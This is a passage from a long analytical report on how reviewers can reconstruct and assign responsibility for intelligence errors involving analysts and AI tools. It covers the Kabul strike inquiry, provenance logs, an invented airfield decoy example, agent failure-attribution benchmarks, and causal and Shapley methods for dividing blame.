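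The directive also gives little guidance on joint errors. McMahon notes that it does not explicitly address technology, although its requirement to describe "methodologies" could cover the use of an AI tool. Analysts may not know that a tool produced a finding they rely on, in which case they cannot disclose it. McMahon proposes requiring analysts who use generative AI to rely on independent judgement and be able to explain it. The proposal would not cover non-generative tools, such as a detector that draws boxes on images. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* lists what confidence should accompany machine-generated findings among the questions still open in 2026. A reviewer therefore has no settled rule for what a reasonable analyst should have done with the algorithm's output.

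The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) recommends a bill that would make the existing standards law and separately require labels on AI outputs used in lethal targeting. The bill would also require most assessments that combine several types of intelligence to include a section on their sources, uncertainties, assumptions and alternatives. That section would give a reviewer a record of the analyst's reasoning from before the error was discovered. However, the bill exempts products of fewer than 300 words, and its definition does not cover reports based on imagery alone, so many of the short, fast reports that support targeting could fall outside it.

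### Reasonable people and unreasonable procedures

Said concluded that the Kabul strike broke no law and attributed the deaths to errors in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. The Department of Defense summary calls the use of the rules of engagement "understandable" given the information available and the perceived threat. Three days before the strike, an attack at the airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans, and intelligence indicated that more attacks were imminent. Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) reports that Said found no individual criminally negligent and described "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved".

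The Intercept (2021) called the evidence behind such strikes "razor thin" and noted that Said had not shared the specific intelligence. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* found his conclusions strikingly narrow. He had repeatedly advised against generalising from a "very unique" strike to the wider drone programme, but the article argued that his own account raised doubts about the programme's basic methods. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC), an advocacy group, called for changes to US targeting policy.

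Said's main finding and the critics' objections may both be right, because they concern different things. A team can act understandably under a procedure that gives it hours of ambiguous video and no effective way to challenge a mistaken first impression. A high threat makes any alarm more credible but does not help a team tell one car from another. Said evidently saw room for improvement in the procedures, since his recommendations included measures against confirmation bias and a review of how teams check for civilians before a strike.

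A reviewer should therefore ask whether the people involved acted reasonably under the procedures they had, and whether those procedures were reasonable given what the organisation knew about their weaknesses. The second question requires evidence from other strikes, which a reviewer will not look for after deciding that the case is unique.

### What the analyst and the algorithm had to work with

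Before comparing the analyst's performance with the algorithm's, the reviewer needs to list every source each of them used and trace it to the sensor or person that produced it. A shared input, like the old database entry for the decoy, can lead both to a wrong conclusion even if each analyzes it well.

Three faults can look the same in the final assessment.

| Fault | Example at the airfield | First check |
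|---|---|---|
| Stale or wrong input at the time of use | The database still lists a bomber that left months ago | Compare each input with the ground truth on the date of the assessment |
| Faulty training data | The image is current and clear, but past labels taught the model to identify decoys as bombers | Find out how people labelled similar objects in the training set |
| Faulty inference from good data | The image clearly shows a decoy, and the analyst reports a bomber | Give the same input to competent analysts who do not know the outcome |

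Some wrong entries were correct when created and have since gone stale, while others were wrong from the start. Regular rechecking can catch stale entries, but the others call for better verification when someone creates them. Age also affects how far an analyst should trust an entry. If 3 percent of the buildings in an area change use each year, a particular building has about a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰) of changing use within ten years. An analyst who treats a ten-year-old entry as certain has both relied on doubtful data and made a faulty inference.

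Said's team had the same data as the strike team but reached a different conclusion, which suggests that the Kabul error was a faulty inference. Janes likewise reports that Said found the "interpretation" of the intelligence flawed. But his team also knew that Ahmadi was an aid worker, so the two teams did not judge the data under the same conditions. Outsiders don't have the underlying intelligence, so they cannot check whether all of it was accurate.

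### Separate findings for data and system

In *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, Santoro (2026) argues that public debate confuses data failures with system failures. In a data failure, the information is wrong, so any decision-maker who relies on it is likely to go wrong. His main example is the outdated database entry behind the Minab strike, which he says would have led a human operator to the same conclusion. In a system failure, the input is accurate but the system draws an unjustified conclusion from it. For example, after fighters use a civilian vehicle once, the system might classify all similar vehicles as legitimate targets.

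Santoro, a professor of management, distinguishes bad data from a system that behaves unexpectedly because the two failures have different remedies and different people responsible for them. He looks to those who maintain and verify the data for the first, and to those who designed, validated and authorised the system for the second. An agency that blames data for everything will neglect testing, while one that always blames the system may reject tools that would work well with better data. He therefore wants separate accountability tracks, and would not let an investigation close with a finding on one failure without evaluating the other.

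That rule is sound, but some failures belong on both tracks. Suppose an analyst correctly records a warehouse as an ammunition depot in 2019, and a furniture maker takes it over in 2022. In 2026, software that proposes targets reads the old entry and ranks the building highly, and an analyst approves it as a target. The entry is stale, so this is a data failure. It may also be a system failure, depending on how the software handled the entry's age.

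If the entry included the date of its last check and the software did not use it, the designers omitted an obvious safeguard. If the database stored no such date, the software could not have determined the entry's age from the entry alone, although it might still have compared the entry with recent images. If the software issued a warning and the analyst dismissed it, both the data and the analyst's inference were at fault.

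Santoro asks whether a person consulting the same database would have made the same mistake. In all of these cases, a person who saw only the entry probably would have, so the question does not distinguish between them. The answer shows that the data was enough to mislead someone, but not whether the system should have detected the problem. When the software ignored an available date, either an up-to-date entry or a working age check would have prevented the error, so the reviewer should record both a data failure and a system failure.

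One of Santoro's civilian examples has the same overlap. A model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, missed about two-thirds of cases at Michigan Medicine. Santoro attributes the failure to incomplete and inconsistently coded hospital records. If he is right, a trial on the hospital's own records could have exposed the problem before doctors relied on the alerts, so whoever approved the model without such a trial also contributed to the failure.

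Faulty training data is also hard to place in a two-part scheme. Santoro calls it a data problem in one passage but discusses the resulting bias among the limitations of systems. Recording faulty training data as a separate finding avoids having to choose between the two. Santoro describes his distinction as "only the first cut" and expects later work to divide failures more finely.

### Checklist

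1. Quote each false statement with its author, date, recipients and stated probability.
2. Record the ground truth for the same time and place, along with the evidence for it, and classify the error as a miss or a false alarm.
3. Assemble the information available at the time, and ask competent people who do not know the outcome to judge it.
4. Assess the people against the procedures they had, and the procedures against their record in other cases.
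5. Trace every input to its origin, noting its age and whether the analyst and the algorithm shared it.
6. Make separate findings on the input, the training data and the inference, allowing for more than one fault.

An inquiry has probably skipped this work if its report describes the harm but never quotes the false assessment. It is also a warning sign if the report doesn't date the inputs, or calls a clue obvious although nobody tested whether people unaware of the outcome would notice it. Other signs are that the report treats agreement between the analyst and the algorithm as confirmation without tracing their sources, or blames either "bad data" or "the AI" without a finding on the other.

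## Reconstructing the sequence from records

After stating the error and tracing the inputs, a reviewer establishes what each person and algorithm did, and in what order. The evidence is the provenance record, the stored history of which data, model version and person produced each part of the assessment. A good record lets the reviewer replay the case and see what each person had on the screen at the time.

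### What a replay requires

| Record | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The image as displayed, with its zoom, contrast and overlays | Whether the analyst could have seen the object |
| Model version, settings and threshold | Whether the detector would draw the same boxes again, and whether someone had changed it |
| Prompts and retrieved documents | What a language model had to work with when it wrote a summary |
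| Scores and warnings shown | How certain the software's output looked to the analyst |
| The analyst's first judgement, saved before any cue appeared | Whether the analyst's view changed after the cue |
| Every edit, with its author and time | When the wrong statement entered the text |
| Time spent on each image and report | Whether there was time for a proper check |
| Later approvals, with what each approver saw | Whether anyone else had a real chance to stop the error |

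The archived image can show more detail than the analyst saw on screen, so it cannot replace the image as displayed. Suppose a bomber 40 metres long appears in an image whose pixels each cover half a metre. At full resolution, the bomber is 80 pixels long. But if the image is 40,000 pixels wide and the analyst views all of it on a screen 2,000 pixels wide, the software shrinks it by a factor of 20, and the bomber is only 4 pixels long. A reviewer who zooms in on the archived file will find the bomber at once and may wrongly conclude that the analyst was careless.

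Changed settings cause a similar problem. Suppose the detector gave a shape a score of 0.64 and drew a box because the threshold was 0.60. If engineers have since raised the threshold to 0.70, a reviewer who reruns the detector will get no box and may think the analyst imagined the object. Language model output is harder to reproduce, because the model can produce different text each time and the documents it searches may have changed. If a summary mentions "two bombers", the reviewer needs the retrieved documents to tell whether the model dropped the word "possible" or the original report never contained it.

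The Mayfield investigators had a record of the examiner's first judgement only by luck. An imagery system could record the analyst's first judgement by requiring the analyst to enter a count before it displays any boxes. This adds time to every image, and it works less well when the software has also chosen the image, because the analyst then knows that something in it triggered the detector.

### One error in a sample log

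The log below is invented. An assessment reported eight bombers at an airfield that held six bombers and two inflatable decoys at the northern end of the apron.

| Step | Time | Who or what | Event | Part in the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 2024 | Analyst A | Enters the two northern objects in the database as bombers | Introduced it |
| 2 | 4 May 2026, 10:41 | Detector, version 5.2, threshold 0.60 | Marks eight bombers, with scores of 0.64 and 0.66 for the northern two | Repeated it |
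| 3 | 10:52 | Analyst B | Records "six bombers, two unclear" before seeing any boxes | Had doubts |
| 4 | 10:53 | Display software | Shows the boxes, the scores and the 2024 entry together | Passed it on |
| 5 | 10:55 | Analyst B | Changes the count to eight and gives no reason | Could have seen it |
| 6 | 11:20 | Supervisor C | Approves the text after 20 seconds, without the image | Could not have seen it |
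| 7 | 6 May, 09:10 | Analyst D | Reports that a new image shows the northern objects half deflated | Noticed it |
| 8 | 09:40 | Analyst B | Reissues the assessment with six bombers | Corrected the assessment |

Analyst A made the earliest mistake. The detector may have learned its mistake from A's entry or made it independently. The reviewer would need the training data to find out which.

Step 3 matters most for judging Analyst B because it shows that B at first doubted the two objects. Without it, the log would run straight from the boxes to "eight bombers", and B would seem unable to tell a decoy from an aircraft. The log doesn't show why B gave up the doubt, because the boxes and the database entry appeared at the same moment and either could have changed B's mind.

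Supervisor C could not have found the error by spending longer on the text before approving it, because C's screen showed only the sentence about eight bombers and not the first count. If the software had carried "two unclear" forward, C would have had a reason to ask for the image.

Analyst D noticed the error and Analyst B corrected the assessment, but nobody corrected the database, so the false entry can still mislead later analysts and models.

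### Coding errors by introducer, catcher and fixer

*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) applied similar labels to real errors. The study followed one scientist working with a team of AI agents at the National Synchrotron Light Source II, a US facility that produces intense X-ray beams for studying materials. A lead agent turned the scientist's instructions into tasks for four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose the next measurement, and produced reports and plots. The team worked for more than 50 hours over three sessions, and the system kept every message.

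Afterwards, an AI model searched the transcripts for corrections, which are messages showing that an earlier claim or action was wrong. For each correction, it looked for the message that introduced the error, the one that first identified it, and the one that reported a fix. A link between messages counted only if at least two of three further AI checks accepted it. The three sessions contain 392 corrections in total.

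| Error introduced by | Errors | Caught by the scientist | Caught by the agent that made it | Caught by another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scientist | 21 | 2 | not applicable | 19 |
| The lead agent | 190 | 27 | 88 | 75 |
| A specialist agent | 145 | 26 | 39 | 80 |
| No introducing message found | 36 | 2 | not applicable | 34 |

Agents introduced 335 of the errors, or 85 percent, and the scientist introduced 5 percent. The agents also sent more than 80 percent of the messages and wrote over 99 percent of the text, so their larger share of the errors does not show that they were more error-prone. Most of the scientist's errors were slips, such as naming the wrong data folder or giving a value off by a factor of ten.

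The scientist caught 53 of the 335 agent errors, or 16 percent. The share was 19 percent in the first session, 9 percent in the second and 21 percent in the third. The agents often caught a mistake before the scientist had a chance to, so these percentages don't measure how likely a person is to spot a given error.

The scientist caught many errors by looking at plots and asking whether the results made physical sense. In one case, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 millimetres apart, and the lead agent confirmed the setting. The scientist then noticed on a plot that the measured points still lay on a 0.05 millimetre grid, and a specialist agent corrected the code. An intelligence reviewer should treat a logged threshold with the same caution, as evidence of what someone entered. Only the detector's output can confirm that the software used it.

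Depending on the session, 59 to 68 percent of the corrections involved at least two participants in introducing, catching or fixing the error. The scientist spotted 57 of the problems but fixed only one error across all three sessions. An inquiry that recorded only who fixed each error would therefore have almost no record of the scientist's involvement.

The coding is less reliable for individual errors than for these totals. An Anthropic model did the coding, and the agents it judged also came from Anthropic. Two OpenAI models then rechecked every correction and accepted the full chain of links in 84 and 79 percent of cases, while a human annotator accepted 18 of 21. Luthra and colleagues therefore base their findings on aggregate shares. These shares come from one scientist at one instrument and may differ elsewhere.

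A bigger problem for intelligence work is that the coding begins with corrections, so it leaves out every error that nobody noticed. It also has no label for someone who could have caught an error but didn't. Analyst B at step 5 would appear in such a dataset only as the person who later fixed the report. A reviewer has to add the missing label by working out what each person could see.

### Automatic reading of logs

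Reading logs by hand is slow, so researchers have tested whether language models can do it for systems made of several AI agents, where most steps are already text. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined the task that later studies have largely adopted, in which a model is given the log of a failed run and must identify the agent responsible and the step at which it made the decisive error.

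Under one definition, an error is decisive if the run would have succeeded with a correct action at that step, the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones going right. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. Because the definition assumes that everything after the correction goes well, it favours early mistakes over later ones that might have spoiled the result anyway.

Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them and were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. Du and Chen quote the best average scores, which came from two different methods. A model that read the whole log at once was best at naming the agent, while one that went through it step by step was best at finding the step. Random guessing would have averaged about 21 percent for the agent and 12 percent for the step, so the best method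 for steps was only slightly better than chance. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, its accuracy fell almost to zero.

Scores have risen considerably since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) tested newer models with plain instructions. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) had a model first map which steps used the results of which earlier steps, then trace each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects. In one log, a browsing agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings at step 12, an assistant misread it at step 16, and the wrong answer appeared at step 19. The method correctly picked step 16 as the source of the error.

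| Study | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best methods | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best models | Who&When, short logs | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, best models | Who&When, long logs | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all logs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, text sample | 85.4% | 80.3% |

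The highest scores come from the easiest material. According to *ReCast* (2026), each case in Who&When Pro is a successful run that failed after a single error was inserted, so the cause is known. On the naturally occurring failures in Who&When, the same method with the same model found the right step about half the time. The long-log scores from Zheng and colleagues are also rough, since they are consistent with a test set of only 28 cases, where one case changes the result by 3.6 points.

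Finding the approximate location of an error is easier than finding the exact step. Deng and colleagues located the error to within three steps in up to 71.7 percent of the Who&When cases, but giving one model the whole log did as well, at 72.8 percent. Many of these logs have ten steps or fewer, so a seven-step window covers most of the run. Such a tool could suggest where a reviewer might start reading a long log, but the reviewer would still need to check its answer.

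Part of the difficulty is that Who&When records what each agent wrote but not the instructions and messages it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that, because of this gap, developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21 percent of the failures in Who&When. They collected 220 new failures with complete records and had a model attribute them with and without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. Removing both cut the model's accuracy from 66 to 54 percent in identifying the agent responsible, and from 30 to 17 percent in identifying the step. This is good evidence for saving what each participant saw as well as what each produced. Accuracy also fell, to 59 and 26 percent, when the model had the full records but not the correct answer to the task, which intelligence reviewers often lack too.

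The benchmarks do not all use the same rule for assigning blame. Chen and colleagues look for the point where failure became inevitable. If a later checker was explicitly responsible for catching a mistake and missed it, they assign the failure to the checker, because the run could still have recovered until then.

The two rules can attribute the airfield error to different people. Under the earliest-error rule, the decisive error is Analyst A's database entry, provided that a correct entry would have led to a correct report. Under the other rule, it is Analyst B's change at step 5 if B was the last person with a duty to check the identification, or Supervisor C's approval if that duty extended to C. Applying the second rule requires information about people's duties that the log may not contain. Its result also looks like a finding about cause but depends partly on a judgement about responsibility.

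Error attribution usually names one agent and one step. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that researchers could extend this to failures with several interacting causes. For joint errors, a list of those causes would be more informative than a single name.

### What US rules require

No public US rule requires all the records in the list above. The main rule on sources is ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206). It dates from January 2015, and a 2026 list of directives kept by the Federation of American Scientists shows no amendment. The 2007 version it replaced required "consistent and structured sourcing information" for the significant reporting behind a judgement, according to the Federation's *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities*. Under ODNI's related *ICD 208*, readers should be able to find and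 retrieve the sources, but analysts should avoid exhaustive lists.

A reviewer can use these rules to trace the airfield assessment back to the satellite image and the database entry. The rules are less useful for the detector. Pangea Research's *Sourcing for OSINT* points out that neither ICD 206 nor the analytic standards in ICD 203 cover how analysts should document their use of an AI tool.

MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data AI Services Guidelines* reports that a companion standard, ICS 206-01, explains how to cite AI-generated reports and services, including classification models and generative AI. The standard covers publicly available information, commercially available information and open-source intelligence. It could therefore apply to detections that an agency buys from a satellite company, but apparently not to those the agency's own detector makes on a classified image.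 A legislative provision catalogued by the Emerging Technology Observatory calls on the Director of National Intelligence to brief Congress on the AI guidance in ICD 203, ICD 206 and related directives.

The US Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, include a broader requirement that AI be traceable. Relevant staff should understand the technology and how it was developed, and the methods, data sources and design documents should be open to audit. Such documents would help a reviewer find out how decoys got into the training data. But a detector could have complete design documents but no record of which version ran on 4 May or what Analyst B saw.

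NGA's "machine-generated GEOINT" label describes the product itself. According to Breaking Defense, Whitworth suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 members of the US intelligence community to use such a label routinely. ExecutiveGov reported that he wanted the president, the secretary of defense and combat commanders to understand the label, and that he said it marked products human hands had not touched.

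A reviewer who finds this label knows that no analyst interpreted the image, which rules out several explanations. They can infer much less from the absence of a label. If an analyst accepted eight machine-drawn boxes and then approved the assessment, it may carry no label because an analyst was involved, even though the software did most of the identification. The label as Whitworth described it also doesn't identify the model version or threshold, so a reviewer would still need the log.

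### What a log leaves out

A click on "confirm" doesn't show whether the analyst examined the northern end of the apron, glanced at it or approved all eight boxes together out of habit. Time stamps can only rule out a check. An analyst who had the image open for half a second cannot have checked eight aircraft, but one who had it open for 90 seconds may have studied the decoys, counted the other six bombers or answered the telephone. Eye tracking can narrow this down, but few workplaces are likely to have it running when an error occurs.

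Timing data may also become less reliable once people know reviewers use it. An analyst who expects to be judged on viewing time can leave an image open while doing something else.

Reasons are even harder to recover than attention. Luthra and colleagues cite work by Sergei Kalinin and colleagues, who reconstructed microscope activity from recorded events but could not fully recover why people had made their decisions. At step 5 of the airfield log, Analyst B could have trusted the detector, trusted the database or heard from a colleague in the corridor that the bombers were real. If asked after the correction, B would already know about the decoys, which could affect the answer. A one-line reason typed at 10:55 would be better evidence, although people sometimes write down the reason that will satisfy a supervisor.

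Some of the work never enters the system, because analysts talk on the telephone, point at one another's screens and remember sites from earlier assignments. Gaps occur even when a system saves every message, as with the 36 corrections in the X-ray study that had no introducing message. Stored information can also fail to reach the people who need it, as happened with an analyst's note in the Minab case. A reviewer who finds a warning in the files therefore still has to establish who opened it and when.

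## Testing a single case by changing one component

The airfield log shows that Analyst B raised the count from six bombers to eight after the boxes appeared, but not whether B would have done so without them. A reviewer can investigate this with a counterfactual test of whether the error would still have occurred if one component had been different.

### The procedure

The reviewer chooses one component, such as the detector, and replaces its actual behaviour with a reference behaviour, such as what it would have done if set correctly. Everything earlier stays the same, and the later components respond to the change as they normally would. The reviewer then checks whether the assessment still reports eight bombers. If it doesn't, the component made a difference. If it does, either the component made no difference or something else would have caused the error anyway.

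When the reviewer changes one component, the others should work the same way as before, but their outputs may change. If the reviewer removes the two false boxes but leaves B's "eight" in the record, the error persists only because the reviewer has kept a decision that the boxes may have influenced. Someone other than B has to make that decision again, because B now knows about the decoys.

### Rerunning the software

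An archived detector is the easiest component to test. The reviewer runs version 5.2 on the stored image with the original threshold of 0.60 and confirms that it draws the same eight boxes. The reviewer then raises the threshold to 0.70, which removes the two false boxes. The reviewer now knows what B would have seen at the higher threshold, but still doesn't know how B would have acted.

The unchanged run is an essential check because a replay can give the same result every time and still not match the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 intermediate states from a simulated environment for AI agents, with a fixed script in place of the agent. They restored each state five times and compared the copies with the original run. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from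 the original in 9 of the 24 cases when the simulated tools failed at random 5 percent of the time, and in 20 cases when the tools failed 20 percent of the time.

The saved states left out the position of the random number generator. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original. The final score never changed, so comparing only the final scores would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to measure how often an unedited replay matches the original run before they draw conclusions from an edited one. They found no such measurement reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed.

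Language models add a further difficulty because, as Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay*, a model running on a provider's servers can give different answers to the same input even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Suppose a summariser drops the word "possible" from "two possible bombers" in 30 percent of runs. If a reviewer changes an irrelevant setting after seeing this error and reruns the summariser once, there is a 70 percent chance that the word survives and the setting looks like the cause. The reviewer therefore has to run the summariser many times with and without the change and compare how often the error appears.

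Shah's software changes one component of an AI agent's run and then lets the run continue. It can generate a new decision at one step, force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the context or swap the model. Rerunning from an early step also regenerates all the later ones, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which a new decision still measurably changes the outcome. The Who&When benchmark uses the earliest decisive error, so the two rules can lead to different steps in the same log. Shah has tested the method only on small artificial examples with known causes.

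### Giving the case to fresh analysts

To test B's decision, the reviewer can give the image to analysts who don't know the outcome, under the conditions B had. Because B saw the boxes and the database entry together, the reviewer needs to randomly assign the analysts to four groups to separate the effects: one sees both, one only the boxes, one only the entry, and one neither.

Suppose 12 of 20 analysts report eight bombers when they see both cues, and 3 of another 20 do so when they see neither. Among 100 such analysts, about 60 would make the error with the cues and 15 without them. Even if all 15 are among the 60, the cues made the difference for the other 45. If B resembles these analysts, there is at least a 75 percent chance (45 out of 60) that B would have avoided the error without the cues. The chance could be as high as 100 percent, because we can't tell from the experiment whether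 the same people would err in both conditions. With only 20 analysts in each group, the 45-point difference between the rates is also uncertain and could plausibly be as small as 20 points or as large as 70.

More volunteers would narrow the second uncertainty but not the first, because when a process involves chance, several causal models can fit all the observations and still differ on what would have happened in one particular run (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022, *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*). Direct evidence about the person involved can help, and B's first count is better evidence about B than any group average could be.

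Results from fresh analysts can also mislead the reviewer. People who know they are taking a test may look harder than they would during ordinary work. If the volunteers have used the same detector for years, even those who don't see its boxes in the test may have lost the habit of searching the whole apron, and the comparison will then understate the software's influence.

### Correcting the input

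The reviewer can also correct the 2024 database entry. Correcting it only on the analyst's screen tests the entry's direct influence on the analyst. But the entry may also have been used as a training label, in which case the detector would still repeat the mistake. To test the entry's full influence, engineers would have to retrain the detector without that label.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp make the same distinction for AI agents. Editing the history that an agent sees does not undo what the original error changed, so a test of the full effect has to start before the error. The damage that later steps inherit can be considerable. In ChainSWE, a benchmark they cite, software agents repairing a series of bugs succeeded 58.9 percent of the time when each repair started from a clean copy of the code, but 36.5 percent when they had to build on their earlier repairs.

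A correction can also make the test too easy. If the reviewer changes the entry to "decoys, confirmed", the volunteers get information that B could not have had. Removing the entry or marking it "not checked since 2024" would be fairer. The apparent source of a claim should also stay the same. In another experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, language models became 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to correct a false claim when the same words seemed to come from a user, a tool or stored memory instead of the model's own reasoning.

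### Causal models and the but-for test

To interpret such tests, a reviewer has to specify how the components depend on one another. A structural causal model does this with a variable for each relevant event and a rule for how earlier events determine it. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses the example of a forest fire with two possible sources, lightning and an arsonist's match. One rule might be that either source is enough to start a fire, and another that wet wood needs both. To work out what would have happened without the match, the modeller sets that variable to "no match" and leaves the other rules alone.

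The analysis cannot identify a factor as a cause if the modeller treats it as background. If the airfield model has variables for the detector, Analyst B and Supervisor C, but none for the screen that hid B's first count from C, the analysis cannot identify the screen design as a cause. Halpern says there is not necessarily a "right" model, and that disputes about causes are often disputes about models. He considers this an advantage because it focuses the argument on the model, where he thinks it belongs, but an inquiry gains this advantage only if it publishes its model.

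The simplest way to identify a cause is the but-for test, under which a component's failure caused the error if the error would not have occurred without it. According to Halpern, this is perhaps the most widely used test of causation in injury lawsuits. It works well for a false alarm that happened only because both the detector and the analyst made mistakes. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the false report, so both are causes.

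The but-for test fails when either mistake alone was enough to cause the error. Suppose an agency reports a launcher only if the detector and an analyst, working separately, both mark it, and both miss it. Correcting only one mistake would still leave the launcher unreported, so by this test neither mistake caused the miss.

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl fixed the test by letting the reviewer change other facts first. A component is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some suitable alternative circumstances. If the analyst had marked the launcher, the report would have depended on the detector, so the detector's failure is a cause. The analyst's failure is a cause by the same reasoning. The definition restricts which alternative circumstances the reviewer can use, because otherwise almost anything could count as a cause.

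### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern (2004) quantified this idea in *Responsibility and Blame*. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each supporter's vote is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each supporter has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes have to change before any one vote is decisive, so each voter has a degree of 1/6.

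The table applies the formula to a detector and an analyst.

| Error | Detector | Analyst |
|---|---|---|
| A false alarm that needed both mistakes | 1 | 1 |
| A miss where both had to mark the launcher and neither did | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A miss where the detector hid the launcher from an analyst who would have rejected it | 1/2 or 1 | 1/2 or 0 |

These degrees measure how close the outcome came to depending on each component. They add up to 2 in the first row, so they are not shares of the error. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) reports that they broadly match the way people assign responsibility.

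The answer in the last row depends on the causal model. A simple model includes only the detector's silence and the analyst's tendency to reject such tiles. Either would have been enough for a miss, so each has a degree of 1/2. A fuller model also records whether the analyst rejected the tile. The analyst did not, because the tile never appeared on the analyst's screen. In this model, the analyst's tendency is not a cause, and the detector's silence has a degree of 1.

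But the detector's degree of 1 relies on an odd comparison, in which the detector flags the tile and an analyst inclined to reject it doesn't. If the reviewer rules this out as unrealistic, the detector's degree returns to 1/2 and the analyst's stays at 0. Chockler and Halpern find the same pattern in an example where two children throw stones at a bottle and one hits it first.

Strange comparisons of this kind are common when one party reacts to another. In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only after seeing the antidote. The Halpern-Pearl definition counts the antidote as a cause of the victim's survival because it compares what happened with a case where the poison is added without the antidote, although the assassin would then have added none. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that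 accounts for what each party knew when it acted. In simulations of a card game, correcting for such problems changed the players' degrees of responsibility by up to 50 to 112 percent in total, depending on the method. In intelligence work, the same mistake would be to suppose that the detector drew no boxes while assuming that the analyst still reacted to them.

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which is a person's degree of responsibility averaged over the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. Suppose Analyst B thought there was a 20 percent chance that the northern objects were decoys, and knew that if they were, reporting them as bombers would be decisive. B's degree of blame is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. If a competent analyst would have put the chance at 50 percent, the degree of blame by that standard is 0.5. Chockler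 and Halpern recognise both calculations and leave open which one a court should use.

### Dividing an error with the Shapley value

A reviewer who wants shares that add up can use the Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. Suppose tests on the airfield image give the following probabilities of a false report of eight bombers, where "the model" is the detector.

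| Model | Analyst | Probability of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Reference | 0.02 |
| Actual | Reference | 0.10 |
| Reference | Actual | 0.06 |
| Actual | Actual | 0.40 |

Together, the actual model and the actual analyst raise the probability from 0.02 to 0.40, an increase of 0.38. The Shapley value divides this increase between them by averaging what each adds across the two orders in which they can be introduced. If the model comes first, it adds 0.08 and the analyst then adds 0.30. If the analyst comes first, the analyst adds 0.04 and the model then adds 0.34.

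Model's share: (0.08 + 0.34) / 2 = 0.21

Analyst's share: (0.04 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.17

These figures are less informative than they look. The model adds 0.08 by itself and the analyst adds 0.04. The remaining 0.26 comes from their interaction, and the method gives half of it to each by convention. A reviewer who thinks the analyst's job was to catch the model's mistakes could assign all of it to the analyst, making the shares 0.08 for the model and 0.30 for the analyst. The four probabilities are consistent with either split, so it is more honest to report the 0.08, the 0.04 and the 0.26 separately.

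Testing each component alone has the opposite weakness, because it counts the interaction twice. Correcting the model removes 0.34 and correcting the analyst removes 0.30, a total of 0.64, which is more than the 0.38 available. Shah showed this problem with an artificial failure that required two mistakes. Single-step tests overstated the total effect, while the Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and almost zero for an irrelevant third step.

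The probabilities are also hard to obtain. A reviewer can estimate the second row by showing the original boxes to competent analysts, but estimating the last two requires people who behave as B did. Analysts with B's training and workload are the closest available substitute.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) identifies a further problem with the Shapley value, that someone can receive more blame for doing better. Suppose the analyst learns to distrust the faulty model, and the probability of error falls from 0.40 to 0.36. The same distrust would do harm if the model were good, so the probability in the third row rises from 0.06 to 0.12. The analyst's share rises from 0.17 to (0.10 + 0.26) / 2 = 0.18, even though the analyst has made the actual system safer.

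No adjustment removes this problem without giving something up. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can always have these four properties:

- The shares add up to the total loss.
- Equal contributors receive equal blame.
- Those who contribute nothing receive none.
- Nobody receives more blame for improving the result while the others stay the same.

Their own method satisfies a weaker version of the last condition, at the price of leaving some of the loss unassigned.

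They also propose that nobody should receive more blame merely because the evidence about their behaviour is incomplete. A reviewer can apply this by giving each party the smallest share consistent with the evidence. If the probability in the last row could be anywhere from 0.32 to 0.48, the analyst's smallest share is 0.13 and the model's is 0.17. These shares add up to 0.30, but the total increase could be as large as 0.46. The reviewer leaves the rest unassigned.

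### When each side keeps responding to the other

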